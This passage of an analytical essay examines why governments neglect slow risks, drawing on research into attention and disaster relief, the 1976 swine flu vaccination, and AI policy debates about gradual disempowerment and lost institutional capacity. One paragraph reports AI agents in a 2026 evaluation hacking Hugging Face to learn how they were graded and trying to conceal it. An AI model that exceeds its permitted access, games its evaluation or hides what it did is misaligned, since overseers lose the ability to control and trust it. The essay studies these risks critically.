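The reasoning also has a gap. Disproportionate information processing means ignoring signals of a problem for a long time and then reacting to them all at once. In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) point out that researchers had inferred this pattern from what governments did, without measuring the signals they received. A government that triples its defence budget when war breaks out may be reacting in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner reply that a government which weighed many indicators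 would still produce normally distributed changes overall, even if some indicators were erratic. That is true only if no single indicator deserves most of the weight, but a single indicator might deserve it in a war.

### Friction and imitation

Sudden jumps in attention can come from friction or from imitation. Friction arises when people need each other's consent to change anything, so pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance. Imitation can cause a jump without this build-up. For example, after a bad traffic accident, one member of parliament asks the government about road safety. Rivals take this as a sign that the subject matters and ask about it too, and soon parliament is talking about little else. Political scientists call this a cascade. Under friction, the signals of a slow risk at least accumulate, but a cascade can help a slow risk only if somebody starts one.

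Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to separate the effects of friction and imitation in Belgium. They sorted 10,555 parliamentary questions and 180,265 news items from the 1990s into 25 issues. For each party and news outlet, they measured how unevenly its attention to each issue changed over time. They then removed the changes that friction could explain, based on the party's or outlet's own past attention and the time since its last surge. They also removed the changes that imitation could explain, based on earlier changes in attention by the other parties or outlets.

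Their measure was L-kurtosis, a variant of kurtosis that is about 0.125 for a normal distribution and approaches 1 for a very uneven one.

| Average L-kurtosis | Parliament | News media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| Friction removed | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Imitation removed | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| Both removed | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction explains more than imitation in both the media and parliament. Removing imitation after friction lowers the figure by a further 0.020 for the media but only 0.004 for parliament. This difference makes sense because journalists can follow a rival's story without anyone else's agreement, while Belgian members of parliament need their party's approval to ask a question.

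Walgrave and Vliegenthart acknowledge that their measures are crude. A party that asks about an accident a week after its rivals may be copying them, or may have heard the news later. Much also remains unexplained, since 0.446 is still far above 0.125. The researchers suspect that the limits of human attention explain some of the rest, but they could not measure this directly.

### Does attention itself move governments?

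A severe earthquake attracts both reporters and relief money, so coverage and relief would be correlated even if coverage had no effect on officials. To test for an effect, researchers need something that changes the coverage without changing the disaster. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) used other news that happened to compete with disasters for airtime.

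In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered a similar Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, and relief followed.

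Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five, and the networks' evening news covered about one in ten. Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by whether a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the top three stories took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. The comparisons controlled for country, type of disaster, year and month.

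During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news time on the top three stories lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

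News coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points (standard error about 25 points) for disasters that made the news only when little else was happening. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters would have received relief anyway and many small ones would have received none even with coverage.

Big news might also distract officials directly rather than through television. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by excluding the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, and their estimates were similar or larger, though less precise. They also found just as strong an Olympic effect on relief after excluding four politically charged Games. Whether the distraction was direct hardly matters for the attention account, because relief depended on what else was happening in either case.

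The effect of limited attention is harder to separate from the effect of seeking votes. Officials may fund relief for televised disasters because the coverage brings those disasters to their notice, or because they expect good publicity from helping. Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell which, and the second explanation fits the electoral account as much as it fits this one.

Later research on humanitarian aid lends some support to the publicity explanation but suggests that news has a limited effect on spending. In *How news coverage influences countries’ emergency aid budgets*, Scott, Wright and Bunce describe interviews with 30 senior officials from 16 governments with large aid budgets. The officials said that sudden, intense coverage in their national media did increase aid, for instance after the 2020 explosion in Beirut, because ministers wanted to be able to say how they had responded.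 But they said such coverage affected only their fairly small emergency budgets. They planned the much larger annual budgets for long-running crises far enough ahead to prepare an explanation of their choices, so they didn't need to change those budgets in response to the news. Some officials gave extra money to crises that the news had ignored, assuming that other governments would neglect them.

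Officials have an obvious reason to play down television's influence on their decisions, so these accounts may understate it. The accounts are still compatible with Eisensee and Strömberg's results, which concern whether the government sent relief, not how much it sent. For most of the period they studied, a disaster declaration initially released no more than $25,000, although larger sums could follow. News coverage might often determine whether a government responds at all but have little effect on where most of the money goes.

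### News storms and distracted voters

Walgrave and colleagues tested the idea of a threshold more directly than the budget studies had, by measuring both the signal and the response. They compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. They defined a "media storm" as a burst of coverage that grows by at least 150% within a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page and lasts at least a week. When there had been no recent storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage for a topic was associated with an extra 0.26 points in its share of hearings. The figure was 0.39 if there had been a storm in one of the previous three months, and 0.53 if there had been storms in two of them.

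Surveys of what Americans considered the country's most important problem did not significantly predict congressional hearings. This fits the limited-attention view better than the idea that Congress simply follows voters' worries.

The evidence for a threshold is less clear than these slopes suggest. Storms made the slope steeper but also lowered its starting point, so according to the published estimates, a storm goes with extra hearings only if the topic takes up more than about 18% of front-page coverage over three months. Hearings also seem to influence coverage, although less than coverage influences hearings. Walgrave and colleagues do not claim that the news has an effect separate from the events it reports.

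When a visible crisis takes up public attention, other matters receive less scrutiny. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan studied this in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (2018), using 200 natural disasters in the United States and votes in the House of Representatives on 1,525 bills between 2005 and 2017. On the day a disaster struck, the evening news gave about 0.6 minutes less to politics, and coverage stayed low for about three days. When Superstorm Sandy arrived in October 2012, just over a week before a presidential election, political coverage fell to about half its normal level.

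For every $100,000 more that one side donated than the other, a member was 2 percentage points more likely to vote with that side on ordinary days and about 5.5 points more likely on the day of a disaster. The average gap was only about $30,000, so for a typical member the disaster added about 1 percentage point to the chance of voting with the bigger donors.

The effect is small. It does not seem to come from the disaster's direct damage, since it also appeared among members from unaffected states. Kaplan and colleagues also found no signs that party leaders had rescheduled controversial bills. Their results don't show that donors buy votes, because members may share their donors' views and feel freer to act on them when fewer people are watching. For slow risks, the worry is that a crisis might make it easier to weaken an unrelated safety rule, although the study did not single out such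 votes.

### Which disasters make the news

If coverage helps to decide who gets relief, victims of less newsworthy disasters lose out. The American networks in Eisensee and Strömberg's study covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5% of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. They estimate that a food shortage would have to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. That ratio is very rough, because the data included only 38 food shortages. They also estimate that a disaster in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

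More recent data show a similar bias. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more foreign outlets wrote about a country in the three days after a disaster there.

| Type of disaster | Average rise in foreign coverage |
| --- | --- |
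| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological disaster, such as a transport accident | 2.9% |
| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought or extreme temperatures | No reliable rise |

A drought has no clear first day, so a three-day window probably misses some of the later coverage. That explains the result for floods much less well, and Fetzer and Garg found nearly the same pattern when they extended the window to a week on either side of the start date. Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people, which suggests that editors may have thresholds of their own. Social ties between countries mattered too. In Fetzer and Garg's predictions for the German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh received about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy.

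### When attention does not lead to prevention

Even a disaster that dominates the news may not lead a government to prevent the next one. Galanis and colleagues explain why with a model of climate policy. In the model, a disaster makes voters think further disasters are more likely, so they demand more mitigation, meaning action to limit future climate change. But the disaster also destroys output and creates rebuilding work, which leaves less money, staff time and political attention for anything else. If this second effect is larger, mitigation falls even though voters want more of it.

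Very severe disasters may therefore lead to less mitigation than moderate ones. A worse disaster gives voters a stronger reason to want mitigation, but it also leaves the government with more to rebuild. In the model, the benefit of reducing the risk a little further can level off when voters already expect another disaster, while the cost of rebuilding keeps growing.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the argument with the eight major storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had exceptionally many disasters that year by their own historical standards. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer mitigation laws than twelve others in the region. Yet concern about global warming tended to rise more between 1989 and 1991 in countries where the storms had done more economic damage.

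They present this as an illustration, not a test, which seems right given that one group has only four countries. None of the sixteen had passed any mitigation laws in the 1980s, so the data can't show whether the two groups were already diverging. Counting laws also gives a sweeping reform the same weight as a minor one.

The wider research they review is mixed, but much of it suggests that concern after a disaster often doesn't lead to policy. Herrnstadt and Muehlegger found that unusual local weather made members of Congress more likely to vote for environmental measures. But Wappenhans and colleagues found that mainstream European parties did not talk more about the environment after severe weather, and that Green parties did so only briefly. Otto and colleagues found that, across 85 countries, more frequent or severe hazards were generally not associated with better policies for reducing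 disaster risk.

Giordono and colleagues compared 15 cases and found that when local governments do change policy after extreme weather, they usually try to limit the damage from the next event and seldom try to cut emissions. This may be sensible for a single town, since a levee protects its own residents, while cutting its emissions would make almost no difference to the climate. But if every town reasons this way, climate change, the slow risk behind the floods, keeps growing.

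## The view that putting visible problems first is often right

The electoral and attention accounts explain why governments might neglect slow risks, but neither shows that any particular case of neglect is a mistake. Neglect may often be reasonable, because today's harm is certain while a forecast harm may never happen, and officials will usually know more about the forecast harm next year. People who are suffering today may also have a stronger claim to help than people who might suffer later.

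### What waiting is worth

Suppose engineers suspect that a dam has a hidden fault. The government can reinforce the dam now for $40 million, or wait for a warning sign, such as seepage, and make emergency repairs for $100 million if one appears. If the dam is faulty and nobody repairs it, it will fail and do $2 billion of damage.

If the only alternative to reinforcing the dam were to do nothing, reinforcement would be worth its cost whenever the probability of a fault exceeded 2%, because 2% of $2 billion is $40 million. But a government that waits for a sign pays the $100 million only if there is a fault. At a probability of 10%, waiting costs $10 million on average, a quarter of the cost of acting now. Waiting stays cheaper until the probability reaches 40%. Economists use the term "option value" for what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. If a test for myopia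 leaves out this value, some sensible delays will be wrongly classed as short-sighted.

The example so far assumes that the warning always comes in time. If the dam can fail without warning, waiting risks harm that later spending can't undo. Suppose a faulty dam gives a timely warning 90% of the time. A fault then costs a government that waits an average of 0.9 × $100 million + 0.1 × $2 billion, or $290 million. Acting now is the better choice once the probability of a fault exceeds 40/290, or about 14%.

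| Chance that the warning comes in time | Probability of a fault above which acting now is better |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 40% |
| 90% | about 14% |
| 50% | about 4% |
| 0% | 2% |

The government can also pay for better warnings. Suppose the probability of a fault is 10%, and $5 million of instruments would raise the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%. Reinforcing the dam costs $40 million. Waiting costs $105 million on average without the instruments and $34 million with them, including their price. Waiting is therefore the best choice, but only if the government buys the instruments.

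Governments also receive many warnings at once. If engineers suspect 100 dams and only one has a fault, reinforcing them all would cost $4 billion and prevent $2 billion of damage. New technologies are harder still, because the list of things that might go wrong is endless and anyone can add to it, so governments need some way to choose which risks to prevent. This is a good reason not to act on every alarming forecast, but it doesn't make visibility a good way to choose. American television networks covered volcanoes far more readily than food shortages, for reasons that had little to do with how many people died.

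### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976, a swine flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic appeared among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It infected about 200 of them and killed one or two, but most cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. President Gerald Ford soon announced a $137 million programme to vaccinate the whole country. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, report that the programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks.

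Nobody ever isolated the virus outside Fort Dix. But some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that early surveillance suggested the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Officials suspended the programme in December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in all. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review the government commissioned, found that the health authorities also lost credibility.

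Officials had good reason to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would normally have slaughtered the roosters, after which they could not have started again for several months. But the government did not have to decide in March whether to inject everyone. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that it should have separated the two decisions. It could have made the vaccine at once and set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

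Officials also treated an unnecessary programme as almost harmless. One scientist told Neustadt and Fineberg that the government's vaccine advisers had considered four cases: a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a programme. By this account, they saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme, and left out side effects and lost trust. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, which made it hard to argue later that the chance had fallen far enough to change course.

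Sencer and Millar, who both worked on the programme, maintain that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. Officials feared that if they waited for a second outbreak, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, which is a serious objection to the trigger. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if they had the supplies. But at the programme's actual pace of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about 44 weeks. A visible epidemic would surely have sped up vaccination, though perhaps not by enough.

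The political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs, real or perceived, without benefits to offset them. Maor's LSE essay *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines* distinguishes overreaction by error from overreaction by choice. Officials may choose to overreact to please the public or to appear well informed, according to Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019). If so, the wish to win votes can lead to too much prevention as well as too little. A drawback of the definition is that it includes perceived costs and benefits, so a programme that works can look like an overreaction to people who never see the disaster it prevented.

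The swine flu programme also does not fit neatly into the case for putting visible problems first, because memories of 1918 made the threat unusually vivid. It is better evidence against rushing to act on frightening forecasts than against patient work on slow risks.

### The claims of people suffering now

Many people think the government should help someone who is hungry or ill today before it protects others from something that may never happen, even if prevention would avert more harm in total. A government can account for this belief by giving present harm extra weight. For example, the invented county choosing between road repairs and a flood warning system could justify repairing the roads if it counted present harm at least 1.6 times as heavily as future harm.

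As with discounting, it would have to use the same weight in its other decisions. The argument is also much stronger for hunger than for potholes, because it depends on how badly off people are. The date of a harm is a poor guide to that. Most of the people a flood would kill five years from now are already alive, and some may be poorer than the drivers who complain about the roads.

### AI as a normal technology

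Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. They call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in early 2025, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

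Narayanan and Kapoor also object to ranking AI risks by expected harm. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from a precise model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore start with "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They call the general aim resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

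Most of this is prevention rather than waiting. They also think that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as concentrated power and the erosion of trust matter far more than the catastrophes. Their argument supports putting documented problems ahead of speculative ones, but it does not justify ignoring structural risks.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose early restrictions, such as licences for powerful models or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The journalist Derek Thompson defended strong government intervention in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions fall on companies and not on the criminals who misuse their products. They also think restrictions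 would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that longer delays would require harsher restrictions. They point out that the US government restricted encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

The dam example suggests a reply on Thompson's behalf. A government can lift a temporary restriction, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If the model might be very dangerous, restricting it keeps the choice open. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with a few months.

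Their case also depends on warnings coming in time. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks. But they also thought the incident supported their view that danger grows gradually, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at concealing what they had done.

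That is encouraging, but the incidents that come to light are the ones that agents failed to hide, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling resilience the most neglected defence. They also planned regular tests of whether AI could carry out AI research by itself. Like the instruments in the dam example, these tests were meant to give early warning of its effects.

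After that summer's incidents, speculative risks were visible. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September, as had happened about once a year since 2023. If that is right, a government that followed the headlines in those weeks would have put a forecast catastrophe ahead of harms people were already suffering.

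### African governments' priorities

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how African governments weigh AI's promise against its risks. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies or frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They coded each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its plans were. They sorted the public statements by whether governments mainly promoted growth, mainly stressed regulation or combined the two.

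All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasised development. Six scored low on safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high. When governments discussed safety, they focused on what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They largely overlooked structural risks, such as concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology.

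The finding about structural risks is less firm than it appears from the scores. The published scores combine both kinds of safety, so the finding rests on Iluobe and Selvan's reading of the documents rather than a count. The two kinds are also hard to separate, since Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, which look like structural risks. And the documents show what governments say about AI, which may differ from what they fund.

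Iluobe and Selvan consider whether this neglect is reasonable because AI safety is a kind of luxury good for governments that have already met basic needs. The businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not even be talking about AI while people there lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important risks, including disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs, have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. They also argue that the choice between safety and development is partly artificial, because large technology companies help decide which problems governments prioritise.

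These governments discuss most of the harms already under way, so those harms don't show that neglecting structural risks is unreasonable. Neglecting some structural risks may well be sensible. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and a health ministry short of nurses would gain little by spending money to influence who controls the most advanced systems. Dependence on suppliers is different, because each government signs its own contracts for data centres and software. Insisting on the right to move its data to another supplier could cost a government little now, while switching after ten years of dependence could cost a great deal.

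### When the signal comes too late

The case for waiting fails when a warning comes too late to act on, as in the last row of the dam table. This is especially likely with structural risks. A dam may seep before it fails, but officials who gradually lose the ability to check an AI system's decisions may not notice until they need to overrule one and nobody knows how.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They conclude that governments must start before such systems exist. Governments could do this and still wait to decide on particular restrictions. In 1976, the government had to order the vaccine before the manufacturers slaughtered their roosters, but it could have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating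 anyone. Hiring and training people who understand AI is more like ordering the vaccine, because a government that puts it off until an emergency will not have those people in time.

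## The view that AI will turn the bias into a lasting loss of human control

Kerr County got its flood sirens only after more than a hundred people had died, but its officials could still respond to what had gone wrong. On the most pessimistic view, future governments may lose that ability. Officials would hand more and more decisions to AI systems that favour whatever draws attention, until nobody in government had the expertise to notice a mistake or the authority to correct it.

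This view builds on the argument Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their functions, without any sudden takeover. Sahoo added the claim that policy myopia is the main way this loss would happen.

### Why institutions serve people

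Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, both because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if its leaders care little about them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

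AI could make a state less dependent on its citizens. If machines did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose customers to firms that replaced them. Governments would feel similar pressure from rival governments. Companies that gained from replacing workers could also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for a government to protect the workers who remained.

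Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent a lasting loss of human control. They also think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

The process could begin while people still do most of the work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If these teams work faster and win most of the business, even though their output reflects human values less faithfully than unaided work would, important work will drift away from what people value. *Who's in Charge?* shares two authors with the original paper, so it extends the argument more than it confirms it.

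None of this would necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A benefits office that could not function without its AI system would not meet that standard, because the government could still replace the system or hire more staff. Sahoo's argument is about how governments might lose these options too.

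### From short-sightedness to lost control

Sahoo assumes that governments have artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and use it to help decide where money goes. Sahoo then proposes three mechanisms, each of which makes the next more likely.

It begins with salience capture, the claim that an institution comes to allocate resources by what draws attention rather than by consequences. Suppose the county that had to choose between road repairs and a flood warning system buys an AI system to sort reports and recommend spending. If the AI system is designed to hold people's attention, as many social media feeds are, it will put the damaged roads at the top of the list every week. Officials may fund the roads even if they know the warning system would prevent more harm, because the public sees and rewards road repairs. Each new crisis also makes human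 deliberation look slow. A committee takes weeks to reach a decision that the AI system can make in seconds, so the county lets the system make more of its decisions.

The county then starts to lose institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise and authority it needs to analyse problems and act on them. Its flood specialist is repeatedly sent to emergencies and eventually leaves for a job where planning is possible. The county never decides to close its prevention office, but after some years the office can no longer do prevention, and nobody can check the AI system's recommendations. Sahoo argues that once capacity falls below a certain threshold, the county will not rebuild it, because that would mean spending heavily on people to do work that AI already does faster.

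The last mechanism is the lock-in of old values. Designers must choose an AI system's goals, and they can include only what people care about at the time. Sahoo's example is a system from 2026 that gives too little weight to the welfare of digital minds. If people decided in 2050 that this welfare mattered a great deal, they might no longer have the expertise to change the system. Institutions that can't revise their goals are also less able to resist whatever is drawing attention, which strengthens salience capture.

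Sahoo thinks ordinary safeguards could speed up the loss of human control. If a government keeps a public register of objections to AI decisions, people may trust the system more, even though hardly any objections succeed. Officials can then delegate more decisions to AI with less resistance.

The loss of capacity is the most convincing of these steps, since people leave jobs they can't do properly. Salience capture depends on what designers tell the system to maximise, and a county could ask for a ranking by expected harm instead. Lock-in is also uncertain, because governments replace software and amend laws, sometimes after decades of neglect.

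It is also doubtful that policy myopia would be the main route to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues attribute disempowerment mainly to competition, which would put pressure on far-sighted governments too. A government that weighed every future harm correctly might still hand its decisions over to AI because AI made them better. Sahoo does not compare the two routes, and so does not show that curing myopia would remove most of the danger.

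### The model

Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity as an equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α, if capacity goes unused)

C is a government's capacity to question and change AI recommendations. D is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. Sahoo sets δ, the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, at 0.08 a year, and α, the rate at which disuse erodes it, at 0.09. The α term is zero in years when officials still use their capacity. D rises when salience rises or capacity falls, so a government that loses capacity delegates more and then loses capacity faster.

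If a government delegates half its decisions and its staff stay in practice, it loses 4% of its capacity in a year. If it delegates everything and its staff never practise, it loses 17%. At the higher rate, capacity would fall to 69% of its original level after two years and about 3.5% after 18.

In Sahoo's results, capacity passes the point of no return after about 18 years. Standard safeguards, such as the register of objections, delay this to about 25 years. With the lowest values of δ and α it takes 40 to 50 years, and with the highest it takes 8 to 12. Capacity passes this point in every version, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

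However, this outcome is built into the equation. The part in brackets can never be greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. Even if a government always delegated only 5% of its decisions and kept its staff well practised, it would lose 0.4% of its capacity a year. Capacity would take 173 years to halve, but it would eventually fall below any threshold. Different positive values of δ and α change only how long this takes.

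One of Sahoo's own results is hard to reconcile with this. Capacity recovers under the paper's full set of institutional reforms, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery, so the result must depend on something the equation leaves out.

The date depends heavily on where the threshold is, and the text of the paper gives no number for it. At the maximum rate of decline in the main version, 17% a year, the possibilities are:

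| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Years until capacity falls below it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 1% | 25 |

In the slowest version, capacity falls by at most 5% a year, so at least 7.7% would remain after 50 years. If the same threshold applies in every version, it must therefore be about 8% or higher. But in the main version, a government that delegated everything from the start would reach 8% in under 14 years. The 18-year result therefore requires delegation to build up gradually. Sahoo specifies what makes delegation rise or fall but not how quickly, so readers can't recalculate the 18 years from the published equations alone.

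The equations also leave out parts of the argument. They treat salience as an external input and have no variable for values. A separate graph shows outdated values causing a 68% "welfare divergence" by 2050, but no equation explains the figure. Sahoo's abstract describes a simulation of economic, political and cultural systems that amplify one another, but the published equations contain only one capacity.

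### What happens if governments can rebuild

Governments lose expertise, but they also hire and train people. The simplest way to represent this is to let a government restore a fixed share, r, of its missing capacity each year. At full delegation and disuse, the equation becomes:

C(t+1) = 0.83 × C(t) + r × (1 − C(t))

Capacity stops falling when the yearly loss, 0.17C, equals the yearly gain, r(1 − C). This happens when C = r/(r + 0.17).

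| Share of missing capacity restored each year | Capacity after 18 years | Capacity in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 37.3% | 37.0% |

A government whose capacity settled at 37% of its original level would be much weaker, but its capacity would not keep falling to zero. If the threshold were 8%, restoring only 1.5% of the missing capacity each year would keep the government above it indefinitely. If the threshold were 25%, the government would have to restore about 5.7% each year.

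Sahoo could fairly reply that r would not stay fixed, because the argument is that governments stop rebuilding when they have lost too much. One way to model this is to assume that only existing experts can train new ones, so that the yearly gain is rC(1 − C). Capacity then settles at 1 − 0.17/r if r is above 17% and falls to zero otherwise. With r at 10%, capacity ends at 37% if governments can recruit experts from elsewhere and at zero if they have to train their own.

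These versions differ on how public bodies recover, which researchers can investigate. Governments can usually recruit from universities, companies and other governments, which favours the more hopeful version. But if every employer delegated the same work to AI at the same time, there might be few experts left to recruit.

### Where the 8% and 9% come from

Sahoo draws the two rates of decline from research on how organisations and people lose skills, but several of the cited works seem to have little to do with the figures attributed to them. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), which argues that interference explains short-term forgetting better than the passage of time does. That research does not show how fast a budget office would lose the ability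 to analyse a budget.

Sahoo's source for the rate at which organisations lose the ability to adapt is a study of whether diverse management teams help firms expand abroad. The source for what organisations lose when staff change roles is a paper called *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*. Sahoo also cites a 1989 book for an 8% yearly loss of capability after the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Titles can't prove what works contain, and some of the other references, such as a paper on how people work with AI, sound more relevant. But the references need checking before anyone relies on the figures.

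The conversion from months to years is also wrong. Sahoo reports that people who rely on AI lose 10% to 15% each month of their ability to correct it, but then uses the same figures as a yearly rate. Those monthly losses would compound to between 72% and 86% over a year. Similarly, Sahoo turns monthly losses of 5% to 20% from lack of practice into 8% to 12% a year, when they would compound to between 46% and 93%. Either the model's yearly rates are far too low, or the monthly figures are wrong and can't support them.

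δ and α may also partly measure the same loss, since people fall out of practice largely because they have delegated the work. If only the 8% rate for delegation applied, a government that delegated everything would keep about 22% of its capacity after 18 years, compared with 3.5% when both rates apply.

### The federal budget

Sahoo looks to American federal spending for evidence of lost capacity. The paper sorts spending into prevention, such as planning and preparedness, and crisis response, such as relief and economic stimulus. In 2020 dollars, prevention spending fell 39%, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not return to its old level when the economy recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo interprets this to mean that the crisis drew money away from prevention, and the weakened prevention agencies could not win it back.

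The paper describes these amounts as about 86% and 52% of total federal spending, which is impossible. If $150 billion were 86%, the total would be about $174 billion, but the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $6.8 trillion in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, Sahoo's prevention spending would be between 4% and 5% of the total in 2007 and less than 2% in 2024.

Sahoo may have meant shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. In that case, crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion while prevention fell. That would be a striking shift, but whether it is real depends on which programmes count as prevention, and the paper gives only broad categories. They must be very broad, since Healy and Malhotra found that the government spent an average of $195 million a year on disaster preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

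Even a real shift could have other causes. In 2011 Congress capped much of the spending it sets each year, which could have reduced prevention spending without any loss of expertise. The case also isn't a test of what AI does to governments, because people still drew up the budget during that period. And a fall of 39% over 17 years is about 2.8% a year, far slower than the model's maximum of 17%. At that pace, prevention spending would take almost 90 years to fall to 8% of its original level.

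### What remains as a hypothesis

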